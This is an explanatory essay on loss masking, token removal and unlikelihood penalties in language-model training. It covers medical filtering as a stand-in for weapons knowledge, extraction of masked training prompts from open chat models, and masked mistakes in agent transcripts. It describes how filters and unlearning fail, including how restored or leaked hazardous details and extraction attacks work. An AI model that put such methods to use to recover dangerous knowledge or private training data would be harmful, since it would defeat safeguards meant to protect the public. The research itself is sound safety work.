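Rathi and Radford masked text on a whole subject, medicine, throughout the training of new language models. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. The models could still write medical words but almost never used them correctly. Masking worked this well largely because the models knew no medicine to begin with, and it was much less effective when it started partway through training.

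Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They wanted to keep medical knowledge out of the models while preserving knowledge of other subjects, including biology, the subject closest to medicine. They counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology and disease as medicine, but not psychology, wellness, public health or pregnancy.

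### Finding the medical tokens

The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A list of medical words would not have been enough, because "virus" can refer to an illness or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford used an autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Anthropic's Claude models described its features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 remained after a quality check.

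A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, so it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on a sample of these labels because running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training text would have taken too much compute. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token. Its predictions differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens, and some of the labels were wrong.

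### Loss masking and token removal

Rathi and Radford tested a loss mask alongside token removal, which replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. Removal uses the same masked loss, with mᵢ = 0 for flagged tokens, but the model reads a different text:

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃₁, …, x̃ᵢ₋₁)

where x̃ is the text with the placeholders put in. Suppose the classifier flags "penicillin" in "The doctor gave her penicillin and sent her home". Neither method trains the model to predict "penicillin". With the mask, the model reads the word before predicting "and sent her home", whereas with removal it reads a placeholder. In the terms of Yuan and colleagues, masking takes away only the token's target role, and removal takes away its context role as well.

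Removal leaves gaps in the text, which make the remaining words harder to interpret. Masking keeps the text coherent, but Rathi and Radford note that the model may form useful representations of the medical words in its input.

Their headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. For the largest model trained with token removal, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the estimate was less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train it. Because larger models also train on more text, computing power grows with roughly the square of model size. The filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. Deleting whole medical documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold,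 equivalent to an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is for removal, not masking. Rathi and Radford show the slowdown for masking only in a chart and don't give a number. They report that token-level filtering beat document filtering at every model size, so the slowdown for masking is more than 30-fold for the largest model.

Two other tests separate the methods more clearly. The first measured how much medical text a model needed in fine-tuning to relearn the subject, with RMU as the comparison. RMU is an "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject. For the second test, Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of the models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests.

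| Largest models (1.8 billion parameters) | Loss masking | Token removal | Deleting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slowdown on medical text | above 30× (exact value only in a chart) | over 7,000× | about 30× |
| Medical text needed to restore the knowledge, relative to RMU | 3× | 13× | 1.5× |
| Refusals after refusal training | slightly fewer health refusals than the unfiltered model | twice as many health refusals as the unfiltered model | ordinary requests refused almost as often as health questions |

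Rathi and Radford think refusal training is easy for a model trained with removal because it only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, masking should help less, because a masked model has had medical words in its input throughout training and they are already familiar to it.

### Why loss on medical text favours masking

Rathi and Radford warn that loss on medical text is "privileged" as a measure of masking. It measures how well the model predicts medical tokens, which is what masking stops the model from being trained to do. A high loss could mean that the model lacks medical knowledge, or only that it rarely writes medical words.

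Suppose a masked model has still learned that vitamin C cures scurvy, but training has made every medical word 100 times less likely than it should be. After "Scurvy is treated with", the loss on the correct answer is higher by log 100, or about 4.6. The model still ranks that answer above every wrong medical answer, so the higher loss doesn't mean it lacks the knowledge.

In a related experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by training an adjustment to the logits before measuring the loss. An adjustment that made medical words 100 times more likely would cancel the 4.6 in the example. In another experiment, they checked the loss token by token, in case a few extremely improbable words had raised the average.

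Rathi and Radford instead fine-tuned their largest models on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions to teach them to answer with a letter. A masked model that had learned the cure for scurvy could then choose the right option without having to produce a medical word.

The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Scores on biology questions fell slightly with token-level filtering, and scores on more distant subjects did not fall. These results are much better evidence than the loss that the models had failed to learn medicine, but they can't show how completely the models failed, because a model with a little medical knowledge might also score near chance. Smaller models could not be tested this way because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for a useful comparison.

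### Medical words without medical knowledge

The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, whether it was in fluent English, and whether it was factually correct, even if it didn't answer the question.

According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 4 times less relevant and coherent and 10 times less correct, but the chart caption gives these drops as 3 times and "up to 20×". Neither the text nor the caption gives separate figures for masking and removal, and "up to 20×" may describe only the method with the larger drop. By both accounts, correctness fell much further than relevance or coherence.

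The paper prints each model's answers to five randomly chosen questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the masked model listed "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes. It described an arterial thrombus, a blood clot, as an infection of the heart and liver. Its test for telling a cold from Covid was whether the temperature was below freezing. Asked whether an eye disease caused by diabetes could be corrected, it gave sensible advice about diet and exercise that did not address the eyes.

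The model trained with removal did no better on botulism, which it described as the formation of a larger cell through cell division. Five questions are too few to tell which method produced worse answers.

The masked model had no medical training targets, and its mistakes suggest that it answered from the nearest subjects it had learned. Bullying and self-esteem belong to psychology, diet and exercise to wellness, and freezing temperatures to the everyday meaning of "cold". None of these counted as medicine, so the model had trained on them as usual. The worked example predicts this kind of generalization, though a handful of answers can only illustrate it.

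Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models wrote medical words if the prompt contained them, but almost always used them wrongly. In experiments by Lazić and colleagues, models could not copy tokens that had never been training targets. The results probably differ because few medical words were excluded that thoroughly from Rathi and Radford's training. The classifier missed some of them, and many long words consist of tokens that also occur in other words. The general conversations used to train the chat versions may also have contained medical words.

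### Harms that depend on being right

Masking medical text made these models less likely to combine medical words into true statements, and this effect was much stronger than the drop in the likelihood of the words themselves. Whether this prevents harm depends on the type of harm.

Instructions for making a weapon have to be correct to work. If a procedure has ten steps and a model independently gets each one right half the time, it produces a fully correct procedure about once in a thousand attempts, even if every attempt reads like chemistry. Masking can therefore reduce harms of this kind even if the model uses technical vocabulary just as often.

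The near-chance exam scores are no reason to expect a mask to stop abuse, because an insult can be as ill-informed as the masked model's explanation of botulism and still be an insult. The toxic completions in the Reddit experiment did not depend on the model knowing anything.

Botulism can kill, and someone who believes it comes from peer pressure may not go to a hospital. An unfiltered model of the same size correctly named contaminated food as the cause. If a developer masked medical text to make a model safer and then let the public ask it health questions, the masking would create a danger.

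Wrong answers about weapons can also contain useful information. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter model hazardous biology questions after applying RMU. It answered 91.2% of them incorrectly and refused almost none. Three language models checked its answers for practical details such as quantities, materials or procedures, and at least one of them found such details in 13.8% of the answers. On the 142 questions where a correct answer would itself have been dangerous, they found them in 38.7%, compared with 88.7% before RMU. The model had learned the subject before RMU, so it had true details to reveal. A model that had never learned the subject should have fewer, but a low score for correctness would not prove that its answers were harmless.

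Filtering real weapons-related text has had a smaller effect than filtering medicine. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but near-chance scores in medicine don't guarantee the same result on the subjects that medicine stands in for.

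A user can also supply the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work showing that models trained without dangerous documents could still use dangerous information that a search tool gave them. Masking seems unlikely to prevent this, and might make it easier, because a masked model has had such text in its input throughout training.

### Starting without the knowledge

An untrained model assigns almost no probability to the correct answer to a medical question, so masking the loss on medical text may be enough to keep it from learning that answer. If a model has already learned medicine, the facts are in its weights, and masking does not remove them.

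Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters normally for part of the run and then switched on the loss mask. When masking began 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective than masking from the start, as measured by the compute slowdown. Masking for the remaining 60% of training did not undo what the models had already learned about medicine.

A method that actively suppressed medical text should have worked better in that time. The models probably did forget some medicine, but the amount of effectiveness lost by starting late fits abstention much better than suppression. Masking only while fine-tuning a finished model would start later still, so most of the model's medical knowledge should survive.

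RMU illustrates suppression. After RMU, the 1.8-billion-parameter model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal, although a few steps of fine-tuning reversed much of this. The model trained with token removal had learned little medicine, but it was never trained to predict medical text as badly as possible.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) likewise write in *DETER* that filtering provides "no explicit signal" about how a model should behave on the filtered subject. Their models, also trained from scratch with medicine as the target, show how much that behaviour depends on the remaining text. In the largest, with about 1 billion parameters, deleting medical documents raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 compared with no filtering, while removing medical tokens raised it by 3.04. Neither method trained the model to give wrong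 answers, but token removal left it with less information for working out the right ones. Token removal also raised the loss on general text by 0.06, while document deletion lowered it by 0.02.

### Medical text that the classifier missed

Even a small miss rate leaves a lot of medical text unmasked in a large corpus. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 1.8-billion-parameter model processes 36 billion tokens in training. If a fifth of those were medical and the classifier missed 5% of the medical tokens, the model would still train on 360 million of them.

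Much of the medical text in FineWeb-Edu is also scattered through pages about other subjects. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the other 40% or so fell in between.

Short passages like these can teach a model a good deal. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, some of which contained a few words of French, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". Although nobody had set out to teach GPT-2 French, it could use the language at a basic level when prompted. The French tokens counted towards the loss, as does a medical span that the masking misses.

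To measure the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and trained new models. Small increases above the original 11% error rate made filtering considerably less effective. Once the labels were poor, further errors made less difference.

Arithmetic explains at least part of this pattern. If a classifier misses 2% of medical tokens instead of 1%, the model trains on twice as much medical text. Missing 51% instead of 50% increases the amount by only a fiftieth, so fixing an error matters most when few errors remain.

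Random errors may be a more lenient test than real ones, because they spread the missed tokens over every topic. As with the private values, a real classifier may repeatedly miss the same thing, such as most mentions of one rare disease. An average medical score would then not show what the model had learned about that disease.

Missed text has even more influence when there are no unmasked alternatives. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering out the Spanish stories. When they let even a few through, the model quickly got better at predicting Spanish. As in the worked example, the missed stories had almost no unmasked alternatives, because a story that begins in Spanish seldom continues in English.

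A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it misses less medical text but flags more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking. With enough scale, the models came closer to doing badly on medicine and well on everything else, because larger models could learn other subjects from the harmless text that remained. However, the stricter masks made every model somewhat worse in general.

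Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in far larger models, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

Masking could be more vulnerable than removal to classifier misses. If the classifier flags the symptoms in a case report but misses the diagnosis, a masked model trains on the diagnosis with the symptoms in its context and can learn the connection between them. With removal, placeholders replace the symptoms, so the model has little to connect to the diagnosis. Masking has an advantage only if the diagnosis also appeared earlier in the report, because the model can then copy it, as with the bank customers' codes. Rathi and Radford did not test this directly, but it could partly explain why medical knowledge was easier to restore after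 masking than after removal.

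## Masked user messages and faulty steps in chat and agent training

Rathi and Radford's loss mask worked well because their models had never learned medicine. More often, developers mask text that the model can already write. In chat training they mask the user's messages, and in training on worked solutions or agent transcripts they often mask the faulty steps.

Masking user messages or faulty steps doesn't remove abilities the model already had. Chat models still write convincing user messages, and one reinforcement learning run made some questions a million times more likely, although the model only read them as context. A model trained with mistakes masked repeats them much less than one trained without the mask, but it can still make them more often than it did before training.

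### User messages that a chat model can still write

In a chat transcript, special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models, describes fine-tuning on the target tokens "while masking loss on prompt tokens". *Command A* (2025) also describes masking prompts this way. Llama 3's next stage, preference training, compares two answers to the same message, so it doesn't train the model to write the message either.

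Developers differ over which assistant messages to train on. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of the model that was trained on every assistant message in a conversation, and another, which reasons before answering, that was trained only on the last message and its reasoning. For agents, which act by calling tools such as a web browser, the mask usually also covers tool outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states the rule as training on the tokens the model generated and masking everything from the user or the environment.

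Most user messages are harmless, and developers mask them because the model's job is to answer them. They are still a useful test of whether masking suppresses text, because the mask covers a whole category of text that the model could write before the masked training.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the markers that open a user's turn, and the models continued with plausible requests. Xu and colleagues collected 4 million requests this way and had the models answer them. Over half of the larger model's requests were for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, planning or maths. A base model (one without chat training) fine-tuned on a selection of this data matched Meta's own chat model on some tasks.

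Xu and colleagues note that the method works even when chat training masks the requests. They suspect that the models keep an implicit memory of the kinds of requests they have read, but they do not settle the question. A simpler explanation is that the base model had already learned to write questions and requests from the many on the web. Because masked requests contribute zero loss, chat training does not teach the model to stop writing them.

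The models must have learned at least one part of the format, the end marker, in chat training. Xu and colleagues let each request run until the model produced this marker. Llama 3 uses the same marker to end users' messages and assistants' answers, and ordinary web text doesn't contain it. The model most likely learned to write the marker at the end of answers, where it counts towards the loss, and generalized to the end of user messages, where the mask excludes it.

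In normal use, that marker also keeps user text out of a chatbot's output. The model writes it after answering, and the program stops generating. If generation continued, the model could write the user's next message.

### How chat training changes the probability of user messages

Magpie shows that chat models can write user messages, but not whether chat training made those messages more or less likely. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) made a rough comparison in *Flipping the Dialogue* by measuring the perplexity of real user messages under base and chat models. They also trained base models to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

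| Model | Perplexity on WildChat | Perplexity on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 89.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 26.19 | 40.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on user messages | 5.60 | 14.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.68 | 84.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 26.08 | 35.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on user messages | 8.30 | 18.58 |

WildChat and PRISM are collections of real conversations with chatbots. For the models trained on user messages, the training data came from other WildChat conversations, so PRISM is the fairer test.

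The chat models had lower perplexities on user messages than the base models in all four comparisons. If chat training suppressed user messages, their perplexities should have been higher. On WildChat, the 8-billion-parameter chat model gave each token about 3.8 times the probability that the base model did, on geometric average. Its perplexity was still much higher than that of the model trained on user messages.

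Part of this improvement probably did not come from masked training. Naous and colleagues instructed the chat models to imitate a user, using the wording that gave the lowest perplexity on separate WildChat conversations. The format may also have hurt the base models' predictions. On WildChat, the 8-billion-parameter base model did much worse than the 1-billion-parameter one, although larger models normally predict text better. When they supplied a summary of what the user wanted, the gap on PRISM nearly closed for the larger models (40.86 for base, 36.29 for chat) but remained wide for the smaller ones (53.54 for base, 20.80 for chat).

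However, models trained on user messages did better when they started from a base model than from a chat model. Naous and colleagues suggest that chat training on synthetic assistant text moves a model away from the way people write. Chat training could therefore make a user message more likely to appear after the right marker, but also make it sound more like an assistant.

### Recovering the training questions

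In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the messages a chat model writes come from its training data. They gave OLMo 2 13B the opening of a user's turn, drew a million samples at temperature 1, and compared them with the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples.

They compared texts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings score close to 1. One sample was an arithmetic question with the same wording as a training example but mostly different answer options. It scored 0.986 with the embedding model but 0.699 in a character-by-character comparison, well below the 0.9 that researchers often require to count a text as memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what their method can extract. A test that counts only exact copies, as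 in the experiment with the invented email signature, can therefore miss many near-copies.

These matches don't show that OLMo 2 learned the questions from a masked stage. The scores compare each question together with its answer, and the answers were training targets. Matches were also much more likely for examples similar to ones in earlier stages of training, where developers normally count the loss on every token. Barbero and colleagues note that developers increasingly include chat and reasoning data in those stages. Even if OLMo 2's fine-tuning masked the questions, the model could have learned many of them before fine-tuning.

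**Reinforcement learning.** Barbero and colleagues' other experiment separates the stages better. They used Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained directly from a Qwen2.5 base model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. PPO raises or lowers the probability of the model's own answers according to their reward. The question is only context, so PPO never trains the model to predict it, just as if it were masked from the loss.

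Some of the 100,000 samples reproduced training questions word for word, including one that asked for a fourth-degree polynomial divided by 2 + 3z. Barbero and colleagues also measured the likelihood of the training questions under the base model and the final model. Many were more likely under the final model, and some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Raising the probability of every token in a 40-token question from 53% to 75% makes the whole question about a million times more likely, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The change would be easy to miss at any single token, but it matters a great deal for extraction. In 100,000 samples, the chance that the question appears at least once rises from about one in a million to 63%.

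Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, can explain why the base model gave these questions any appreciable probability, but not why that probability then rose. Barbero and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The model may train on the questions indirectly, because its answers repeat them. The answer to the polynomial question begins by restating the whole division, so rewarding that answer makes the polynomial a training target. But the model can copy the polynomial from the question, and in the banking experiment described earlier, training on details that the model could copy did little to make it memorise them.

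Generalisation could also explain the change. Reinforcement learning on thousands of maths answers could teach the model that chats in this format are about maths, which would make maths questions more likely after the opening markers, even ones outside the training set. Measuring the same change on unseen questions of the same type would help to separate this from memorisation. If the probability of unseen questions rose as much, the model would have learned the subject and style of the questions without memorising them individually.

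These attacks require control over the chat markers, so they apply directly only to open models. In such models, the usual mask does not reliably keep users' messages private. An ordinary request is easier to recover than a random password because the model has trained on many similar requests, while no other text helps the model predict the password.

### Wrong steps in worked solutions

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a model needs a mask to learn from solutions that contain mistakes. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on artificial maths problems. Before each correct step, a program could insert a wrong step for a quantity the model could not yet calculate, followed by a marker meaning "go back". At an error rate of 0.2, there was a 20% chance of a mistake before each step, and several mistakes could occur in a row.

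In some runs, a mask covered the wrong quantities. The table gives the average accuracy across all their tests.

| Error rate in the training solutions | Accuracy without a mask | Accuracy with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | no errors to mask |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Including more mistakes in the data raised the scores, and masking them made almost no difference. Each average combines the best scores from two random seeds and two decoding settings, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little. Ye and colleagues concluded that masking the mistakes is unnecessary.

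They also found that the unmasked models seldom made the mistakes they had trained on. At an error rate of 0.2, a model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At 0.5, it went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number.

If these models had made mistakes as often as they appear in the training data, they would have made far more. At an error rate of 0.2, the data contain an average of 0.25 wrong attempts per step, or 2.5 in a ten-step solution. Much of the gap probably comes from decoding. Ye and colleagues used either greedy decoding or a search that keeps four candidate solutions and includes some random sampling. Both methods strongly favour probable text.

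Ye and colleagues explain how a model can train on mistakes half the time and still avoid them. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and the error rate is 0.5. Each correct option then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one 6.25%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable option, so it always picks a correct one, although a randomly sampled step would be wrong half the time.

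Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Sampling at temperature T changes the probabilities to

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

which favours the likelier options more strongly as T falls. Treating each step as a single choice gives these figures:

| Decoding | Wrong first attempt at one step | At least one in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 20% | 89% |
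| Temperature 0.25 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |

If every mistake is masked, the best prediction gives the wrong options zero probability, so a perfectly trained masked model would score zero in every row. The two models look identical under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 the masked model makes no errors, while the other errs on half its steps.

As with the Reddit completions, repeated sampling can reveal bad continuations that greedy decoding misses. If a continuation has probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 87% when p is 2% and k is 100. Measuring probabilities directly, as Barbero and colleagues did for training questions, can detect much rarer continuations. But as they point out, the exact wording of a question can stay improbable while questions in the same style become common, so sampling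 is still useful.

Ye and colleagues' result also depends on the marker after each mistake, which cancels the wrong step so that the final answer can still be correct. Yuan and colleagues, who found that flagging corrupted words helped when masking them didn't, cite this experiment as a case where marking the errors in the input made a mask unnecessary. Harmful text is different, because a reader sees an insult before the model retracts it.

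Masking did matter when Ye and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models already trained on error-free solutions. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. With the smallest matrices and an error rate of 0.2, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2% without masking, but only to 90.5% with it. With the largest matrices, accuracy was 91.8% without masking and 92.7% with it. When they trained all the weights, accuracy was 96.9% either way. A possible reason is that small matrices can learn to imitate mistakes but not to correct them.

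### Faulty steps in agent transcripts

Agents make mistakes even when they eventually succeed, and their transcripts often become training data for other models. Deleting the mistakes would also remove the chance to learn how to recover from them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks the loss on a wrong first answer, but the model still reads that answer while learning to write the critique and revision that follow. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) uses the same approach for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, keeping the error messages and recoveries.

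In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of masking faulty steps for agents that fix software bugs. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on about 18,000 transcripts from a larger model. A typical mistake in the transcripts was asking to see up to line 381 of a file with only 380 lines. A program searched the terminal output for error messages and masked the agent's response that caused each one, except when the error came from running tests or reproducing the bug, since those errors are a normal part of the work.

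| Share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | Errors unmasked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, easier tasks first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, all tasks together | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 32 billion parameters, easier tasks first | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, all tasks together | 48.8% | 51.8% |

The benchmark has 500 tasks, so masking gained 10 to 15 tasks in each comparison. A difference of that size could be chance in any one comparison, but masking did better in all four. The benchmark counts only solved tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents trained with masking still asked for lines that weren't there. They probably did so less often than before training, because most of the tool calls in the transcripts were valid and unmasked, so the agents could learn from those instead.

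Masking mistakes doesn't always help. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), masking improved the agents overall, but the agent trained without it did better on one set of simulated household tasks. The paper suggests this is because those tasks tolerate wrong actions, so an agent that had learned to make some of them explored more.

A developer can also replace a faulty step with a better one and train on that. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) compares the two approaches for a model that plans a robot's actions. Some of the teacher's responses relied on memory that the student didn't have. Masking them raised the student's success rate from 18.1% to 55.2%, while rewriting them raised it to 64.6%. The rewritten data contained more training targets and so required more training steps, but after a similar number of training steps, rewriting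 still achieved 60.2%, compared with 55.2% for masking. Masking only stopped the student from imitating those responses, whereas the rewritten versions also showed it what to do instead.

### Counting the masked sentences

Task success only indirectly measures whether a model repeats what the mask covered. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) counted the unwanted sentences directly, both before and after training.

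They wanted agents to follow a written guide without reading it each time. An agent first solved tasks with the guide in its context. They then fine-tuned the same model on its successful transcripts with the guide removed. The transcripts contained remarks such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it", so ordinary training taught the model to cite a guide that was not in its context. Telling the agent beforehand not to mention the guide raised the share of transcripts with such references from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 household tasks, partly because the agent began to mention that instruction.

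Liu and colleagues therefore trained a detector to find these sentences and masked them. The detector used the model's hidden states and compared how probable each sentence was with and without the guide. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model cited guidance during 500 tasks at a simulated online shop. No model had the guide during this test.

| Model | Attempts that cited absent guidance |
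|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the guide in view | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned without the guide, no mask | 46.0% |
| Fine-tuned without the guide, sentences masked | 3.4% |

Masking removed more than nine-tenths of the problem without reducing task success. Across all the models and tasks that Liu and colleagues tested with full fine-tuning, it reduced the problem by 72.5% to 94.6%. The conditions favoured masking, because the starting model hardly ever cited an absent guide and the transcripts contained plenty of alternatives, such as "I should open the container", which doesn't mention who gave the instruction.

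Even so, the masked model made these references in 17 of the 500 attempts, against 3 for the starting model. The most obvious explanation is that the imperfect detector missed some references, since nearly two-thirds of this model's training transcripts contained at least one. Generalization from the remaining text could also have contributed. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the flagged sentences instead of masking them, the model made more of these references. Tyagi and colleagues saw a similar effect with private details trained at a quarter of the usual weight.

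Each model had only one attempt at each task, so these rates don't show how the risk is spread across tasks. That matters because developers often let an agent attempt a task several times. Tao and colleagues gave their smaller agent 16 attempts at each bug and had another model choose the best attempt, which raised the share of bugs it fixed from 42.2% to 49.6%.

If a problem occurs in 3.4% of attempts, the share of tasks affected over 16 attempts depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. It would be 3.4% if the same few tasks caused the problem every time, and 43% if every attempt at every task carried the same risk. A false citation in a discarded attempt does little harm, but if an agent deletes a file on a live system, choosing a different attempt afterwards does not restore it.

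## Penalising the same tokens instead of masking them

Liu and colleagues' masked agent still cited an absent guide more often than the starting model had, and masking cannot correct that. A penalty uses the same labels but trains the model to give each flagged token less probability. It can therefore make a harmful continuation rarer even where the training text offers no harmless alternative, but it also lowers the probability of tokens the classifier flagged by mistake.

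### The unlikelihood loss

For a flagged token x, the unlikelihood loss is

ℓ = −log(1 − p(x))

To get its gradient, start with the softmax. Raising the logit of x raises p(x) at the rate p(x)(1 − p(x)), and raising the logit of another token v lowers p(x) at the rate p(x)p(v). The loss itself grows with p(x) at the rate 1/(1 − p(x)). Multiplying these rates gives

∂ℓ/∂z(x) = p(x)

∂ℓ/∂z(v) = −p(x) p(v) / (1 − p(x)), for every other token v

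A training step lowers the flagged token's logit and raises the other logits in proportion to their own probabilities. The flagged token's logit falls more when the token is more probable.

At the masked position in the worked example, the model gave H, B and O probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. One step of size 1 on the unlikelihood loss changes their logits by −0.60, +0.45 and +0.15. The probability of H falls to 0.36, while B rises to 0.51 and O to 0.13. With a mask and no related training data, H stays at 0.60.

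Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced this loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in their ordinarily trained model's continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. They penalised every word that had already appeared in the context, except the true next word, and kept the ordinary loss on the true one. Duplicates fell to 28%. A further 1,500 updates, about half of which penalised repetition in the model's own continuations, reduced this to 6%. Perplexity rose only from 25.64 to 26.72.

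In that setting, the model always had a correct word to learn. When a developer penalises an insult that appears in the text, that position has no correct word, so the penalty lowers the insult's probability without favouring any particular replacement.

### Missed spans and wrong labels

The best prediction under a penalty has a simple form. Suppose a token follows some context u times unflagged and n times flagged, and other tokens follow it r times, all unflagged. If p is the token's probability, the total loss is

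L = −u log p − (n + r) log(1 − p) + a part that does not depend on p

This loss is lowest at p = u/(u + r + n). With a mask, the n flagged occurrences drop out of the loss, and the best prediction is p = u/(u + r). A penalty has the same effect on p as replacing each flagged occurrence with some other token.

| What follows the context | Ordinary training | Mask | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| H in 3 of 10 cases, all flagged | 30% | 0% | 0% |
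| H in 90 of 100 cases, a tenth of them missed | 90% | 47% | 9% |
| H in all 100 cases, one missed | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| A harmless word in all 10 cases, 9 wrongly flagged | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Masking and the penalty have the same optimum when harmless alternatives exist and the labels are right. The penalty only reaches it sooner. In the first row, the average gradient on H at the start is 0.30 with the penalty and 0.21 with masking. When H has no alternatives, a single missed span cancels the effect of masking but barely changes the effect of the penalty.

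The last row shows the drawback of the penalty. With a mask, the model still learns the harmless word from its one unflagged occurrence, but the penalty lowers the word's probability to 10%. If the classifier wrongly flags all ten occurrences, the word's probability under the mask depends on generalization, while the penalty drives it towards zero.

Labels that cover whole sentences make this worse, because the penalty pushes each token down in proportion to its probability. In a sentence that begins "You are such a", the model may give "a" a probability of 90% and the insult that follows only 2%. The penalty then pushes "a" down 45 times as hard as the insult.

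### The two losses on the same data

Wang and colleagues tested both losses in each of their experiments. For the fictional authors, a text search had found the names, so the penalty fell on almost nothing else. After training, names appeared in 1.5% of the penalised model's answers, compared with 4.1% for the masked model and 57.5% for the starting model, so the mask alone achieved about 95% of the penalty's reduction. The penalty did not noticeably reduce the model's factual accuracy. Its answers were fully correct 22.3% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the masked model, a difference well within the spread between runs.

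The Reddit labels came from a classifier and were less reliable. When Wang and colleagues penalised the possibly toxic sentences, the model got slightly worse, so they penalised only the 34 million definitely toxic tokens and trained on the 81 million possibly toxic tokens as usual. The mask had covered both groups, so the two methods differ in which tokens they target as well as in the loss.

| Model | Perplexity on unseen, harmless Reddit text |
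|---|---|
| Control, no added Reddit text | 18.78 |
| Ordinary training | 17.41 |
| Mask | 17.14 |
| Penalty | 17.91 |

The penalised model gained only about half as much from the Reddit data as the masked one. It is best compared with the ordinarily trained model, because those two differed only in how they treated the 34 million definitely toxic tokens. Penalising these tokens instead of predicting them raised perplexity by 0.50, although they made up less than 1% of the run. The damage did not extend to OLMo's usual kind of training text, where perplexity was the same to within 0.01 for both losses.

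Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty moved the model away from Reddit's style in general, harmless text included. One possible reason is that most words in a toxic sentence are ordinary, and the penalty's gradient is largest for the words the model predicts best.

Both losses gave a good balance between recognising toxic text and not producing it, even after the models had learned to follow instructions. In the shorter, single-seed runs with more toxic text, the masked model kept the better balance. The penalised models presumably also trained on more possibly toxic text as the amount of toxic text grew, so the penalty itself may not have caused their worse balance.

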